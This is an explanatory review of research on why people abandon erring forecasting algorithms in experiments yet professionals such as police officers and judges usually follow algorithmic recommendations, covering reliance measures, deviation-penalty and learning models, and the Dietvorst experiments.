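# Why people abandon algorithms that err, yet professionals often follow them: reconciling algorithm aversion with compliance bias

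## The two findings and how each is measured

Courts, police forces, welfare offices and employers often give the people who decide individual cases a number or suggestion from a statistical algorithm, but leave the final decision to them. Two bodies of research study how people make that decision, and their results seem to conflict. Psychologists, working mostly with experiments, have found people reluctant to rely on an algorithm even when it predicts better than they do. Researchers who study the files of public agencies have found professionals who follow the algorithm in nearly every case, though staff in some agencies override it often.

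In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast how well applicants to a business school would do. Participants watched a statistical model work through fifteen past applicants. It was wrong about many of them, but the participants' own forecasts were further off. When asked whose forecasts should determine their pay, many participants still chose their own. By contrast, police officers in Spain usually follow the software they use, VioGén, when a woman reports violence by her former partner. VioGén turns the answers to a questionnaire into a level of risk, which officers have the authority to change but hardly ever do.

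The officer follows her software even though it errs, so a general tendency to abandon algorithms that err doesn't explain her behavior. A general tendency to defer to algorithms doesn't explain why the forecaster rejected the better model.

### The terms

Dietvorst and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, so a points checklist that an officer could add up by hand counts as one.

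An algorithm's output can be a prediction or a recommendation. A prediction states a risk, such as a 30% chance that a defendant will miss his court date. A recommendation proposes a response to that risk, such as releasing him without bail. Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a threshold, and whoever sets it has to decide how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one missed hearing. A judge can therefore accept the prediction but reject the recommendation because she would set a different threshold. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes both arrangements. Admissions officers at an American university saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application, with no cut-off attached, whereas a bail reform in Kentucky tied a recommended decision to the defendant's risk score. An override is a recorded decision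 that departs from a recommendation, so an admissions officer who disregards a score has not overridden it.

Algorithm aversion means choosing or weighting an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, in the classic case after seeing it err. The definition refers to accuracy because a person who ignores a bad model is right to do so. Dietvorst and colleagues could call their participants' choice a mistake because the model forecast better than the humans in all five of their studies. Other researchers often cite the paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) object to that reading in *Algorithm appreciation*. They point out that the Dietvorst paper is about what people do once they have seen errors, and that participants who had not seen any forecasts chose the model more often than they chose a human.

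Logg and colleagues coined the term algorithm appreciation for a different comparison. People show it when they give advice more weight if told it comes from an algorithm than if told it comes from a person. This comparison doesn't take the accuracy of the advice into account, so the same person can show appreciation and aversion at once. In one of their experiments, people moved further towards an almost perfect estimate when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, but under either label they moved less than halfway, which was less than the quality of the advice justified.

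Automation bias is a term from research on cockpits and control rooms. It covers acting on wrong automated advice, or missing a problem that the automation failed to flag, when contrary evidence was available. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka calls these commission errors and omission errors. A pilot makes a commission error if the monitoring aid announces a fault, the gauges show none and he acts on the announcement. He makes an omission error if a gauge goes into the red, the aid stays silent and he does not notice.

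In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) applied the idea of automation bias to public officials but changed the test. They asked whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert when other evidence contradicts it. An official who gives in equally to both advisers would show automation bias on Skitka's definition but not on theirs. They found no automation bias on their definition, which rules out a special deference to machines but doesn't establish how much officials give in to bad advice from any source.

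"Compliance bias" is a working label, not an established term, for the case of the officer with her risk score, which neither appreciation nor automation bias quite fits. It means following a recommendation when the professional's own information, properly weighed, favours departing from it. The label is narrower than automation bias because it leaves out omission errors, and it does not imply a particular cause. Explanations of automation bias tend to cite inattention or excessive faith in the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, lists users who overlook signs of error and users who think the system's judgment is better than their own. But a professional might notice the contrary evidence, believe it, and follow the recommendation anyway, because she expects to suffer more for a mistake made against the recommendation than for an equally bad one made in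 line with it. That expected difference is the deviation penalty.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that aversion and over-reliance are not two ends of one scale. On its account, strong automation bias excludes aversion, but a person without automation bias need not be averse, since they may just be using the tool well. This seems right for a general disposition but less clearly right for single cases, because the same officer can override the algorithm one day when it is right and follow it the next when it is wrong.

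### Choice and weight on advice

Dietvorst and colleagues had participants choose whether the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own, would determine their bonus. In most of the studies, that choice committed them for ten forecasts in a row. The measure has real stakes and records a clear decision, but it is all or nothing, so someone who would gladly have averaged the two forecasts has to drop one. When the alternative is the participant's own forecast, the measure also can't separate distrust of algorithms from confidence in oneself. Logg and colleagues point out that people discount most advice in favour of what they already think, so a participant who picks her own forecasts over the model's may be overconfident without being averse to algorithms.

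Weight on advice is a finer measure. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then makes a final estimate. The measure is how far she moved as a share of how far she could have moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose her first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and her final estimate is 50. She moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. Logg and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. If her first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and we can't tell from that case how much she relies on the adviser. An average weight of 0.5 can describe a group in which everyone went halfway or one in which half the members adopted the advice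 and half ignored it.

When the adviser is one randomly chosen person, a judge who wants to be accurate should generally average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people moved only 30 to 35% of the way towards the advice. If the adviser is an algorithm that is clearly more accurate than the judge, the judge should normally give its advice a weight above 0.5.

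Measures of choice and weight can also give different results for a psychological reason. Logg and colleagues cite work in which people stuck with an intuition while admitting that another answer was more likely to be correct. Such a person might name the algorithm as the better forecaster but barely move their own estimate towards its forecast.

### Override rate and deference rate

An agency's files rarely allow either calculation. They typically contain the recommendation and the final decision, so a researcher can calculate the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that professionals override. A low override rate alone is very weak evidence of compliance, because the recommendations that weren't overridden include every case in which the professional and the algorithm would have agreed anyway.

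What bears on compliance is the deference rate. Among cases where the professional alone would have decided differently, it is the share in which she follows the recommendation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance in this way, as a conditional probability:

Pr(final decision = recommendation, given that recommendation ≠ own judgment)

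They leave out cases of agreement because nobody can tell from them whose judgment the person followed.

A professional who handles 1,000 cases and overrides the recommendation in 50 of them has an override rate of 5%. This example assumes that she overrides only where her own judgment differs from the recommendation. If she would have decided differently on her own in 120 cases, she deferred in 70 of them, a deference rate of 58%. If she would have decided differently in only 60, she deferred in 10, or 17%. The override rate is 5% in every row below.

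| Cases in which she alone would have differed | Overrides | Cases in which she deferred | Deference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 120 | 50 | 70 | 58% |
| 500 | 50 | 450 | 90% |

So the same file could come from a professional who never gives way to the algorithm or from one who gives way nine times out of ten. To know which, a researcher has to find out what the professional would have done without the recommendation.

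One method is to ask the officer for her own answer before showing her the recommendation. Researchers on human–AI interaction then compute the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the recommended answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports it alongside the rate of agreement. The drawback is that a busy officer may normally start from the recommendation, which she can't do once she has committed to her own answer.

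The alternative is to use a comparison group that decides the same cases without advice, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for data with no first decisions. Suppose 30% of people who don't see the recommendation decide a case differently from it, compared with 12% of people who do see it. The recommendation then changed the decisions of an estimated 18 of every 30 people who would have disagreed with it, a deference rate of 60%. This rate is a group average, so it can't identify which individuals deferred. Both methods require unaided decisions, which agencies seldom have a reason to collect.

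Even a high deference rate does not establish a bias, because deferring is a mistake only when the professional's own judgment was better. Suppose that each of the 120 disagreements is a yes-or-no decision, that the algorithm would have been right in 96 and the professional in 24, and that she cannot tell which cases are which. If she followed the algorithm every time, she would make 24 errors. Instead she overrides 50 and defers in 70, which produces on average 40 errors from the overrides and 14 from the deferrals, or 54 in all. She accepts 95% of all recommendations but still overrides far too often, so by the definition given above she is averse to the algorithm. An auditor who saw only the override rate would probably have suspected that she deferred too much.

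Guo and colleagues note that human–AI teams frequently do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the humans rely on it too little. Yet when researchers count every accepted wrong recommendation as over-reliance, they trace most of the loss to humans relying on the AI too much. The two conclusions conflict because researchers who count this way are judging reliance in hindsight. Guo and colleagues instead compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. A person over-relies if they defer more often than this benchmark and under-relies if they defer less often. Guo and colleagues measure losses from deferring in the wrong cases separately, because a professional can defer at exactly the right rate and still choose the wrong cases to override.

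### How the findings might fit together

Researchers have four candidate explanations for why people drop an algorithm in one setting and follow it in another.

- People may follow a recommendation when it is the default, meaning the decision that stands, or needs no justification, unless someone acts to change it.
- They may turn against an algorithm only when they can see its errors, which an experimenter displays within seconds and an officer may never learn about.
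- Institutional endorsement, where an employer, court or law presents the recommendation as the approved course, may attach a deviation penalty to every override.
- People may treat advice they sought differently from advice that someone imposed on them.

These can all be true at once, which makes them hard to test on agency files. For example, a police risk score may be the default, have errors that nobody reports back, have the ministry's approval, and appear on every case whether or not the officer wants it.

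A fifth possibility is that the two literatures conflict much less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The experiments measure how people choose between, or combine, their own judgment and an algorithm's. The files measure how often a final decision matches a recommendation. Suppose an officer puts a woman's risk at 40 out of 100, sees a score of 60, and keeps to 40. If the rules call for protection at any risk above 30, both numbers lead to protection. The agency then counts the officer's decision as an accepted recommendation, although the officer's weight on advice was 0.

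## Formal models of following and overriding

An algorithm's recommendation can change what an officer believes about a case or the consequences she would face for a mistake. Either effect can lead her to follow the recommendation, and the agency's records look the same in either case. Economists and management scientists have built models that separate these effects. In these models, a person can distrust an algorithm and still comply with it.

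### The penalty for being wrong against advice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes a judge who must either release a defendant on bail, the risky action, or jail him, the safe one. If she jails a man who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble, she incurs a loss of c_I. If she releases a man who then absconds or commits a crime, her loss is c_II. Correct decisions carry no loss. An algorithm with its own data on the defendant recommends one of the two actions, and the judge combines this recommendation with what she learned in the courtroom, such as how he answered her questions.

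Let p be the judge's estimate of the probability that he would abscond or offend. Releasing him then has an expected cost of p × c_II, and jailing him has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. The two costs are equal when

p = c_I ÷ (c_I + c_II)

A judge who cares only about these costs releases every defendant whose risk is at or below that threshold. The algorithm can affect her decision only by changing p.

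McLaughlin and Spiess then add the deviation penalty. If the algorithm recommended jail and she releases a man who offends, her loss is c_II + Δ_II. If it recommended release and she jails a man who would not have offended, her loss is c_I + Δ_I. The penalty does not apply when she overrides the algorithm and is right, or when she follows it and is wrong. These penalties change the point at which she is indifferent.

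Suppose a wrongful release is four times as bad as a needless detention, so c_I = 1 and c_II = 4, and the penalties are Δ_I = 1 and Δ_II = 5.

| Situation | She releases if the risk is at or below | With these costs |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | c_I ÷ (c_I + c_II) | 0.20 |
| Penalty, algorithm recommends jail | c_I ÷ (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) | 0.10 |
| Penalty, algorithm recommends release | (c_I + Δ_I) ÷ (c_I + c_II + Δ_I) | 0.33 |

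If her estimate of the risk is above 0.10 and no higher than 0.33, she does whatever the algorithm recommends, even when the recommendation contains no information that is new to her.

The harm this does depends on the size of the penalties. McLaughlin and Spiess use an example in which the judge and the algorithm each have one number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the defendant offends if the numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above 0.5. With error costs of 1 and 4, a judge without the algorithm has an average loss of 0.40 per case. If she has the recommendation and faces no penalty, the loss falls to 0.20. The penalties of 5 and 1 cut the share of jail recommendations she overrides from 10% to 5%, but raise the loss only to about 0.22. If the penalties are so large that she always complies, the loss is 0.63, which is higher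 than without the algorithm.

Blind compliance does so much harm here because the algorithm's recommendations are designed for a judge who adds her own information. Given these losses from each type of error, an algorithm that decided alone should jail everyone whose number is above 0.20, but one that advises a judge should recommend jail only above 0.50, because the judge can catch some of the dangerous defendants below that threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that larger penalties never reduce compliance and never reduce the average loss, and that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none.

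These results assume that the judge and the algorithm's designer agree on c_I and c_II. As McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge, a penalty for jailing people against advice could improve the judge's decisions if she cares much less about needless detention than the public does. A strong tendency to follow the recommendation therefore isn't by itself evidence of harm.

### Distrusting the algorithm and following it anyway

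The judge in this model knows exactly how accurate the algorithm is, so she has no reason to lose trust in it. The example below uses invented numbers to add a loss of trust to the thresholds in the table, and is not from McLaughlin and Spiess.

The algorithm recommends jail for a defendant, and the judge, who trusts it, puts his risk at 0.25. The court then circulates figures showing that most defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's recommendation came back for every hearing. When the algorithm recommends jail for a similar defendant, she puts his risk at only 0.15. Her threshold for jailing is 0.20 without a penalty, so she would have followed the algorithm the first time and overridden it the second. The penalty lowers her threshold to 0.10, so she follows the algorithm both times.

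A researcher reading the court's file would find that the judge accepted both recommendations. If a psychologist asked her to bet a bonus on either the algorithm's forecasts or her own, she might drop the algorithm, because nobody would hold that choice against her. Both findings would be correct. Only the second detention is a case of compliance bias, because in the first, at a risk of 0.25, her own view of the case also favoured jail.

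A penalty smaller than 5 would also be enough. Any Δ_II above 1.67 puts her threshold below 0.15, which means she considers a wrongful release about 42% worse when the algorithm advised against it. With a Δ_II of 1, the threshold would be 0.17 and she would override. Even with a penalty of 5, she would release a defendant whose risk she put at 0.08, so the model predicts a few overrides in the cases where she is most confident that the defendant is low-risk.

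A penalty can also produce the opposite behaviour. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models workers who may be penalised when others can see them relying on AI. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the penalty for visibly relying on it is equivalent to losing ten percentage points of accuracy. A worker then keeps her own answer whenever she is more than 70% confident in it, so at 75% she overrides an AI that she knows is more accurate. If her employer instead rewarded visible reliance by the same amount, she would adopt the AI's answer unless she was more than 90% confident in her own.

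So two people with the same opinion of an algorithm could act differently, one following it because her workplace punishes overriding and the other overriding it because hers punishes relying on a machine. This could produce the apparent conflict between the literatures, but the models show only that it is possible. Whether it happens depends on how large the penalties are in real workplaces, which neither model measures.

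### Where the penalty might come from

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the penalty could come from institutions or from psychology. On the institutional side, bad outcomes lead to audits, complaints and lawsuits, and a professional who went against a recommendation has more to explain. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she did not depart from accepted practice. A manager who hired someone who performs badly can more easily defend the hire if the pre-employment test was favourable.

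These pressures are probably unequal, with a large Δ_II and a Δ_I near zero. Patients rarely sue over unnecessary tests, and nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed or whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. If Δ_I is zero, the threshold after a recommendation to release returns from 0.33 to 0.20, and the penalty distorts only the judge's response to recommendations of jail. An institution worried about overcrowded jails could create the opposite pattern.

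The psychological explanation comes from prospect theory, the account of risky choice by Kahneman and Tversky in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point and feel losses more strongly. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the recommendation sets the reference point. A judge who jails a man as advised gets exactly the outcome she compares herself with, so she feels neither gain nor loss. If she releases him against advice and he behaves, she has gained c_I by avoiding a needless detention. If he offends, she has lost c_II, and she counts that loss λ times over, where λ is a number greater than 1. She therefore releases him only if

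p × λ × c_II ≤ (1 − p) × c_I

This is the same as facing a penalty of Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II. When λ is 2.25 and c_II is 4, the penalty is 5 and her threshold is 0.10, as in the table.

Loss aversion of this kind would affect even a judge whose decisions nobody ever reviewed, whereas fear of an audit would not. The two explanations also differ in what happens if every mistake becomes twice as serious, so that c_I and c_II rise to 2 and 8. A judge who fears a fixed penalty of 5 now has a threshold of 2 ÷ 15, or 0.13, because the penalty is a smaller share of what is at stake. For the loss-averse judge, the penalty also doubles, so her threshold stays at 0.10.

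The recommendation's role as the reference point is an assumption. If people instead compared outcomes with what their own first judgment would have produced, loss aversion would make them stick to that judgment and give the algorithm too little weight. This might matter for laboratory tasks that ask for a first estimate before showing the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed recommendations more when they saw them before forming their own view. A shift in the reference point could explain this result, but so could anchoring, the tendency for the first number to pull later estimates towards it.

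The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of papers in *Management Science*, describes related experiments by Bockstedt and Buckman. Participants became more willing to accept help from an AI when their pay was framed as a loss for poor performance rather than a gain for good performance. Losses therefore affect how people use AI, but the experiments tested how pay is framed and don't establish that people take a recommendation as their reference point.

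Some costs of overriding arise whether or not the professional was right, such as having to justify the decision on a form. McLaughlin and Spiess consider such a flat cost as an extension. If overriding a recommendation of jail has a cost d, the threshold becomes (c_I − d) ÷ (c_I + c_II), or zero if that is negative. With d at 0.5 the threshold is again 0.10, so a burdensome form could have as much effect as a heavy penalty for error. The effects differ when the judge is certain that a man is harmless. No penalty for error, however large, will make her jail him, because she runs no risk of being wrong. But she will jail him if filling in the form is worse for her than detaining him needlessly.

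### Withholding some recommendations

If a recommendation distorts decisions, a designer could give it less often. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when the judge is too reluctant to release people against advice, the algorithm should generally recommend jail in fewer cases than it otherwise would. Their proof covers small penalties and requires some technical conditions, including that the judge's private information and the algorithm's are independent given the basic facts of the case.

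They also propose letting the algorithm make no recommendation in some cases. In their example with the two numbers, an algorithm designed without a penalty would recommend release when its number is below a third, jail when it is above two thirds, and neither in between. If there is a penalty for releasing against advice, both cut-offs should move up so that the algorithm recommends jail less often. When the algorithm recommends neither, the judge learns that the case is borderline and has no recommendation to deviate from. Under their assumptions, some version of this algorithm always does at least as well as both the judge alone and the algorithm alone.

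Withholding is harder to justify when the algorithm reports a risk score, because hiding a score destroys information. It can still help if people read a high score as a recommendation to play safe. McLaughlin and Spiess take a case in which each of the two errors carries a loss of 1, and the probability that the defendant offends is the average of the judge's own number and the algorithm's score. A score of exactly 0.5 favours neither action, so the judge should release if her own number is at most 0.5. A score just above 0.5 is almost as uninformative, but it implies a recommendation to jail. With a Δ_II of 1, her cut-off then drops from 0.50 to about 0.17. Hiding scores very close to 0.5 prevents that drop and loses almost no information, but hiding a wider band loses more.

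The remedy depends on how professionals interpret the absence of a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, study this problem using the example of a hiring manager. For each applicant, they define three potential decisions: what the manager would do if the algorithm recommended hiring, if it recommended rejection, and if it made no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation can only push her towards the recommended action, which rules out managers who do the opposite of what the algorithm recommends.

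To calculate a deference rate, a researcher needs to know what the manager would decide without the algorithm. Her decisions on cases where a selective algorithm abstains are a poor substitute because, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out in their 2024 paper, people's responses depend on how the algorithm behaves across all cases. If it abstains only when applicants are borderline, a manager who gets no recommendation can infer that the applicant is borderline, and she may decide differently from a manager who has no algorithm. Researchers have run experiments on how people respond in practice to AI that abstains. In one, by Noti and Chen, people relied more on the advice they did get.

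### Learning when some outcomes stay hidden

In the penalty model, the judge has a correct opinion of the algorithm but acts against that opinion. A person may also never form a correct opinion. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a doctor who decides for one patient after another whether to perform a biopsy, each time with advice from a machine. She knows how accurate her own readings are but not whether the machine is better or worse. A biopsy reveals whether the patient had cancer, and therefore whether the machine was right. If she does no biopsy, she doesn't find out, and her opinion of the machine doesn't change.

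De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias. Computer scientists use the term "selective labels" for data in which outcomes appear only after one of the possible decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender who must make a loan to learn whether the applicant would repay it.

The doctor's opinion of the machine also determines which patients get a biopsy. She follows the machine's recommendation if she is fairly sure it is better than she is, and her own reading if she is fairly sure it is worse. If she is less sure either way, she performs a biopsy either only when both readings point to cancer or whenever at least one does, depending on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy.

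An invented example shows how a doctor can lose trust in a good machine when she learns only from its alarms. Suppose a good machine detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, while a bad one detects 60% and wrongly flags 30%. Each alarm that a biopsy confirms multiplies the odds that she has the good machine by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, and each false alarm divides them by 30 ÷ 10, or 3. Suppose she has the good machine and follows it for 100 patients, 10 of whom have cancer. It flags nine of the 10 with cancer and nine of the 90 who are healthy. After nine confirmed alarms and nine false ones, the odds have fallen to 1/512 of what they were. The machine also correctly cleared 81 healthy patients, but she did not biopsy them and does not count them in its favor.

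She wouldn't follow the machine through all 100 patients. Once her confidence in it drops far enough, she goes back to her own readings. She then biopsies some patients whom the machine would have cleared, finds that many of them are healthy, and begins to regain confidence in it. So she follows it again, until further false alarms lower her confidence once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the condition is rare enough, which with these numbers means that fewer than about 23% of patients have it. In that case, the doctor regularly overrules a machine that is better than she is.

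When the condition is common, she can make the opposite mistake. Suppose she has the bad machine, and 70 of every 100 patients are ill. If she follows it, she sees 42 confirmed alarms and nine false ones, and the odds that it is the good machine rise more than a thousandfold. She never hears about the 28 ill patients it missed. In this range the doctor eventually becomes certain which machine she has, but she may be certain that the bad machine is the good one. The conclusion she reaches depends on her starting opinion and on luck.

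Bail may resemble the clinic where the condition is common. A judge sees how defendants behave on release only if she releases them. If most would behave well, a judge who follows a poor algorithm will mostly see its recommendations to release turn out well, but she won't see which of the people she jailed on its advice were harmless. A deviation penalty would make this worse, because a judge who never releases anyone against advice can't discover that the advice was too harsh. She might then not distrust the algorithm at all, and her compliance would look sincere in an interview as well as in the file.

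The model therefore complicates one of the four candidate explanations, whether people can see the algorithm's errors. Hidden errors can preserve trust in a bad algorithm, but people can also lose trust in a good one when its successes are hidden. The result depends on which of the algorithm's recommendations lead to an observable outcome and how common the condition is.

*Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, presents the work as evidence that people who override algorithms may not be averse to them. Here "aversion" means an inherent mistrust of machines. If aversion is instead judged by the machine's accuracy, a doctor who overrules the better machine is still averse to it, and the model explains how she became so. De Véricourt and Gurkan also examine a doctor with a persistent bias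 towards her own readings. She fails to learn in the same ways, provided the bias is within certain limits.

The model's results depend heavily on the doctor inferring little from the cases in which she doesn't act. In the numerical example with ten cancers, the good machine raised 18 alarms and the bad one would have raised about 33, so a doctor who counted alarms could have told which machine she probably had without an extra biopsy. The doctor in the model doesn't count alarms, and she never performs a biopsy just to test the machine. Avoiding such biopsies is reasonable when a patient would bear the burden, though a hospital could check a sample of cleared patients later by other means. De Véricourt and Gurkan derive these results mathematically and do not test whether real doctors update their beliefs in this way.

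Other theorists avoid the difficulty by assuming that people see the outcome whatever they decide. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) makes this assumption in studying how people learn to make good decisions with an AI's help over repeated interactions, and leaves partial feedback for future work.

### Telling a penalty from a belief

A judge will jail the defendant if she puts the risk at 0.25 and faces no penalty, or if she puts it at 0.15 and faces a penalty of 5. To tell whether a higher risk estimate or a penalty explains the decision, a researcher needs to observe something else that would differ between the two cases.

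| Observation | If she believes the algorithm | If she fears the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| She states her own estimate of the risk after seeing the advice | It is above the threshold she uses without advice | It can be below that threshold although she complies |
| The court removes the recommendation but still shows the same risk score | Her decisions stay the same | She departs more often from what the algorithm would have recommended |
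| Nobody will learn who made the decision | Her decisions stay the same | She overrides more often, if the penalty comes from audits or blame |
| She learns how cases turned out that are normally hidden | Her estimates and her decisions change | Her estimates may change, but her decisions change only if an estimate crosses the lower threshold |

None of these observations is decisive. People may adjust a stated estimate to fit the decision they have already made. Anonymity would not remove a penalty that comes from loss aversion, so a judge who still follows the algorithm when anonymous might be loss-averse or might believe the algorithm.

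The cleanest comparison removes the recommendation but keeps the score, so the judge has the same information about the defendant in both cases. Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky is the closest real example. Even in this comparison, fear of blame might not be the cause of a difference in decisions. The judge can infer from a recommendation what risk the court regards as acceptable, and she might change her own view of c_I and c_II out of respect for it. Complying would then be the right decision by her own standards. A researcher could check for this by asking her what she would decide if she alone were accountable for the result.

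The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes work by Balakrishnan and colleagues on what they call naive advice weighting, in which people always take the same weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's. This explanation involves neither a deviation penalty nor a mistaken opinion of the algorithm. Suppose a judge has learned something in court that puts the true risk at 0.10, while the algorithm, which lacks that information, reports 0.40. If she splits the difference, she arrives at 0.25 and jails a man she should release. When she has no extra information, the same averaging gives the algorithm too little weight. Balakrishnan and colleagues found this pattern in three experiments on predicting demand, and telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced it. If a deviation penalty were the cause, this information would not be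 expected to have that effect.

People may also follow a recommendation because it is less work. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models doctors who can either confirm an AI's diagnosis quickly or make their own. In his main example, the AI route is right 90% of the time and the independent route 95%, an error costs 2,000, and the extra effort of an independent diagnosis is equivalent to losing 60. If the doctor bears a share θ of the cost of errors, working independently reduces her expected loss by θ × 2,000 × 0.05, or 100θ. A doctor who bears less than 60% of the cost therefore confirms the AI's diagnosis, even though she knows her own would be more likely to be right. Xiao chose the figures to produce both kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how much liability would change the behaviour of real doctors.

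Xiao's model and the penalty model make opposite predictions about liability, which gives researchers another way to tell them apart. If doctors follow the AI to save effort, greater liability for all errors should make them follow it less. If they follow it because they fear being wrong against advice, a rule that punishes only those errors should make them follow it more. Greater liability for all errors would also weaken the effect of a fixed deviation penalty, as in the example where both error costs doubled. A hospital that tells its doctors they are "responsible for the final decision" may therefore increase or reduce overriding, depending on whether they expect to answer for every mistake or mainly for those they make when overriding the AI.

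## Experiments where people choose between an algorithm and their own judgment

A participant in a forecasting experiment who ignores the model and forecasts badly loses a few dollars, and no employer hears about it. Her deviation penalty is therefore close to zero, apart from any regret, so her choice mostly reflects what she thinks of the model and of her own judgment.

### Watching a model make mistakes

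Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with almost 2,400 people. In three of them, laboratory volunteers, mostly in their early twenties, played admissions officers at a business school. They read facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each one's percentile among classmates. In the other two, online workers ranked American states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers. The researchers had built a statistical model for each task from the same kinds of facts and described it to participants as sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts".

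Four of the experiments tested what happens when people see the model perform. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had a practice round in which they saw a human's forecasts, the model's forecasts or both, each followed by the true answer. The fourth group had no practice. The practice covered 15 applicants or 10 states. The human forecasts were usually the participant's own, but in one experiment they came from an earlier participant. In the fifth experiment, everyone saw both the model's forecasts and their own.

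Participants then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. In the business-school task, the choice applied to ten forecasts, and each one within five percentiles of the truth usually earned $1. In the airline task, it applied to one forecast, which earned $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

| Task, and the alternative to the model | Participants | Model's average error | Humans' average error | Fall in the share choosing the model |
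|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 361 | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | about 40 points |
| Students, another person's forecasts | 354 | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | about 24 points |
| Airlines, own forecasts | 410 | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | about 13 points |
| Airlines, own forecasts, larger repeat | 1,036 | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | about 15 points |

The last column compares people who saw both forecasters with people who saw no forecasts from the model. Its figures are estimates calculated from the paper's test statistics.

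Of the people who saw both forecasters, 83% had watched the model beat the human. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was clear in the larger airline experiment, which Dietvorst and colleagues ran because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, but in the smaller one it could easily be due to chance. Watching the human make errors, which were usually larger than the model's, did not lead people to abandon the human.

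People were partly right to lose confidence in the model. In the larger airline experiment, people who had skipped the practice expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could place only six. People who had watched it expected about 15, which was closer to the truth and still more than they expected of themselves. Many people made the mistake of betting against the model even though they thought it was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among people with this belief, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

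Participants' confidence in themselves also mattered. In the experiment where everyone saw both forecasters, some people earned $1 for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than five. These participants were less likely to choose the model than people with stricter pay rules. They were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves.

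When Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to compare the model with human forecasters, they rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, and humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has a reason to mind a model's error more than a human's, since she expects the model to repeat it and the human to learn from it. In these experiments the belief was wrong, because participants who practised on 15 applicants with feedback barely improved. Their average error was 29.1 percentiles during the practice and 28.6 afterwards.

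### How this differs from an officer's desk

The experimenters showed participants the errors immediately after each forecast, whereas an officer may never learn how a case turned out. They also asked participants to choose explicitly, with neither option preselected, so keeping their own forecasts took no more effort than adopting the model's. In the business-school scenario, the admissions office had created the model, but nobody told participants that they were expected to use it.

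The experiments had no default and almost no institutional endorsement, and many participants saw the errors. Three of the four candidate explanations predict low use under these conditions. But Dietvorst and colleagues varied only whether people saw the forecasters perform. Their results are good evidence that seeing a model perform can reduce its use, but they don't establish how a default or an endorsement would have affected use.

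Participants also had to choose a forecaster before they saw any of the cases that would count, so they were judging which was better in general. An officer decides after seeing a particular woman's answers, and may think the score is usually right but wrong about this woman. Someone could therefore choose the model in the experiment and still override it often at work.

### Which errors people hold against a machine

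Dietvorst and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so they could conclude that seeing the model perform made people less likely to use it. But they always showed the model's true record, so their results don't separate the effect of watching individual mistakes from the effect of learning that the model is imperfect. In a later series of experiments, they told every participant the model's average error without first showing any of its forecasts. Only 32% of laboratory participants and 47% of online participants then chose to use a model they couldn't alter. Every group received the information about average error, so its effect is unknown, but people can evidently be reluctant to use a model they haven't watched fail.

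People do not always reject an algorithm after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people preferred arguments from a computerised expert system to the same arguments from a human, and still did after seeing the system err. But they also cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm err relied more on human judgment.

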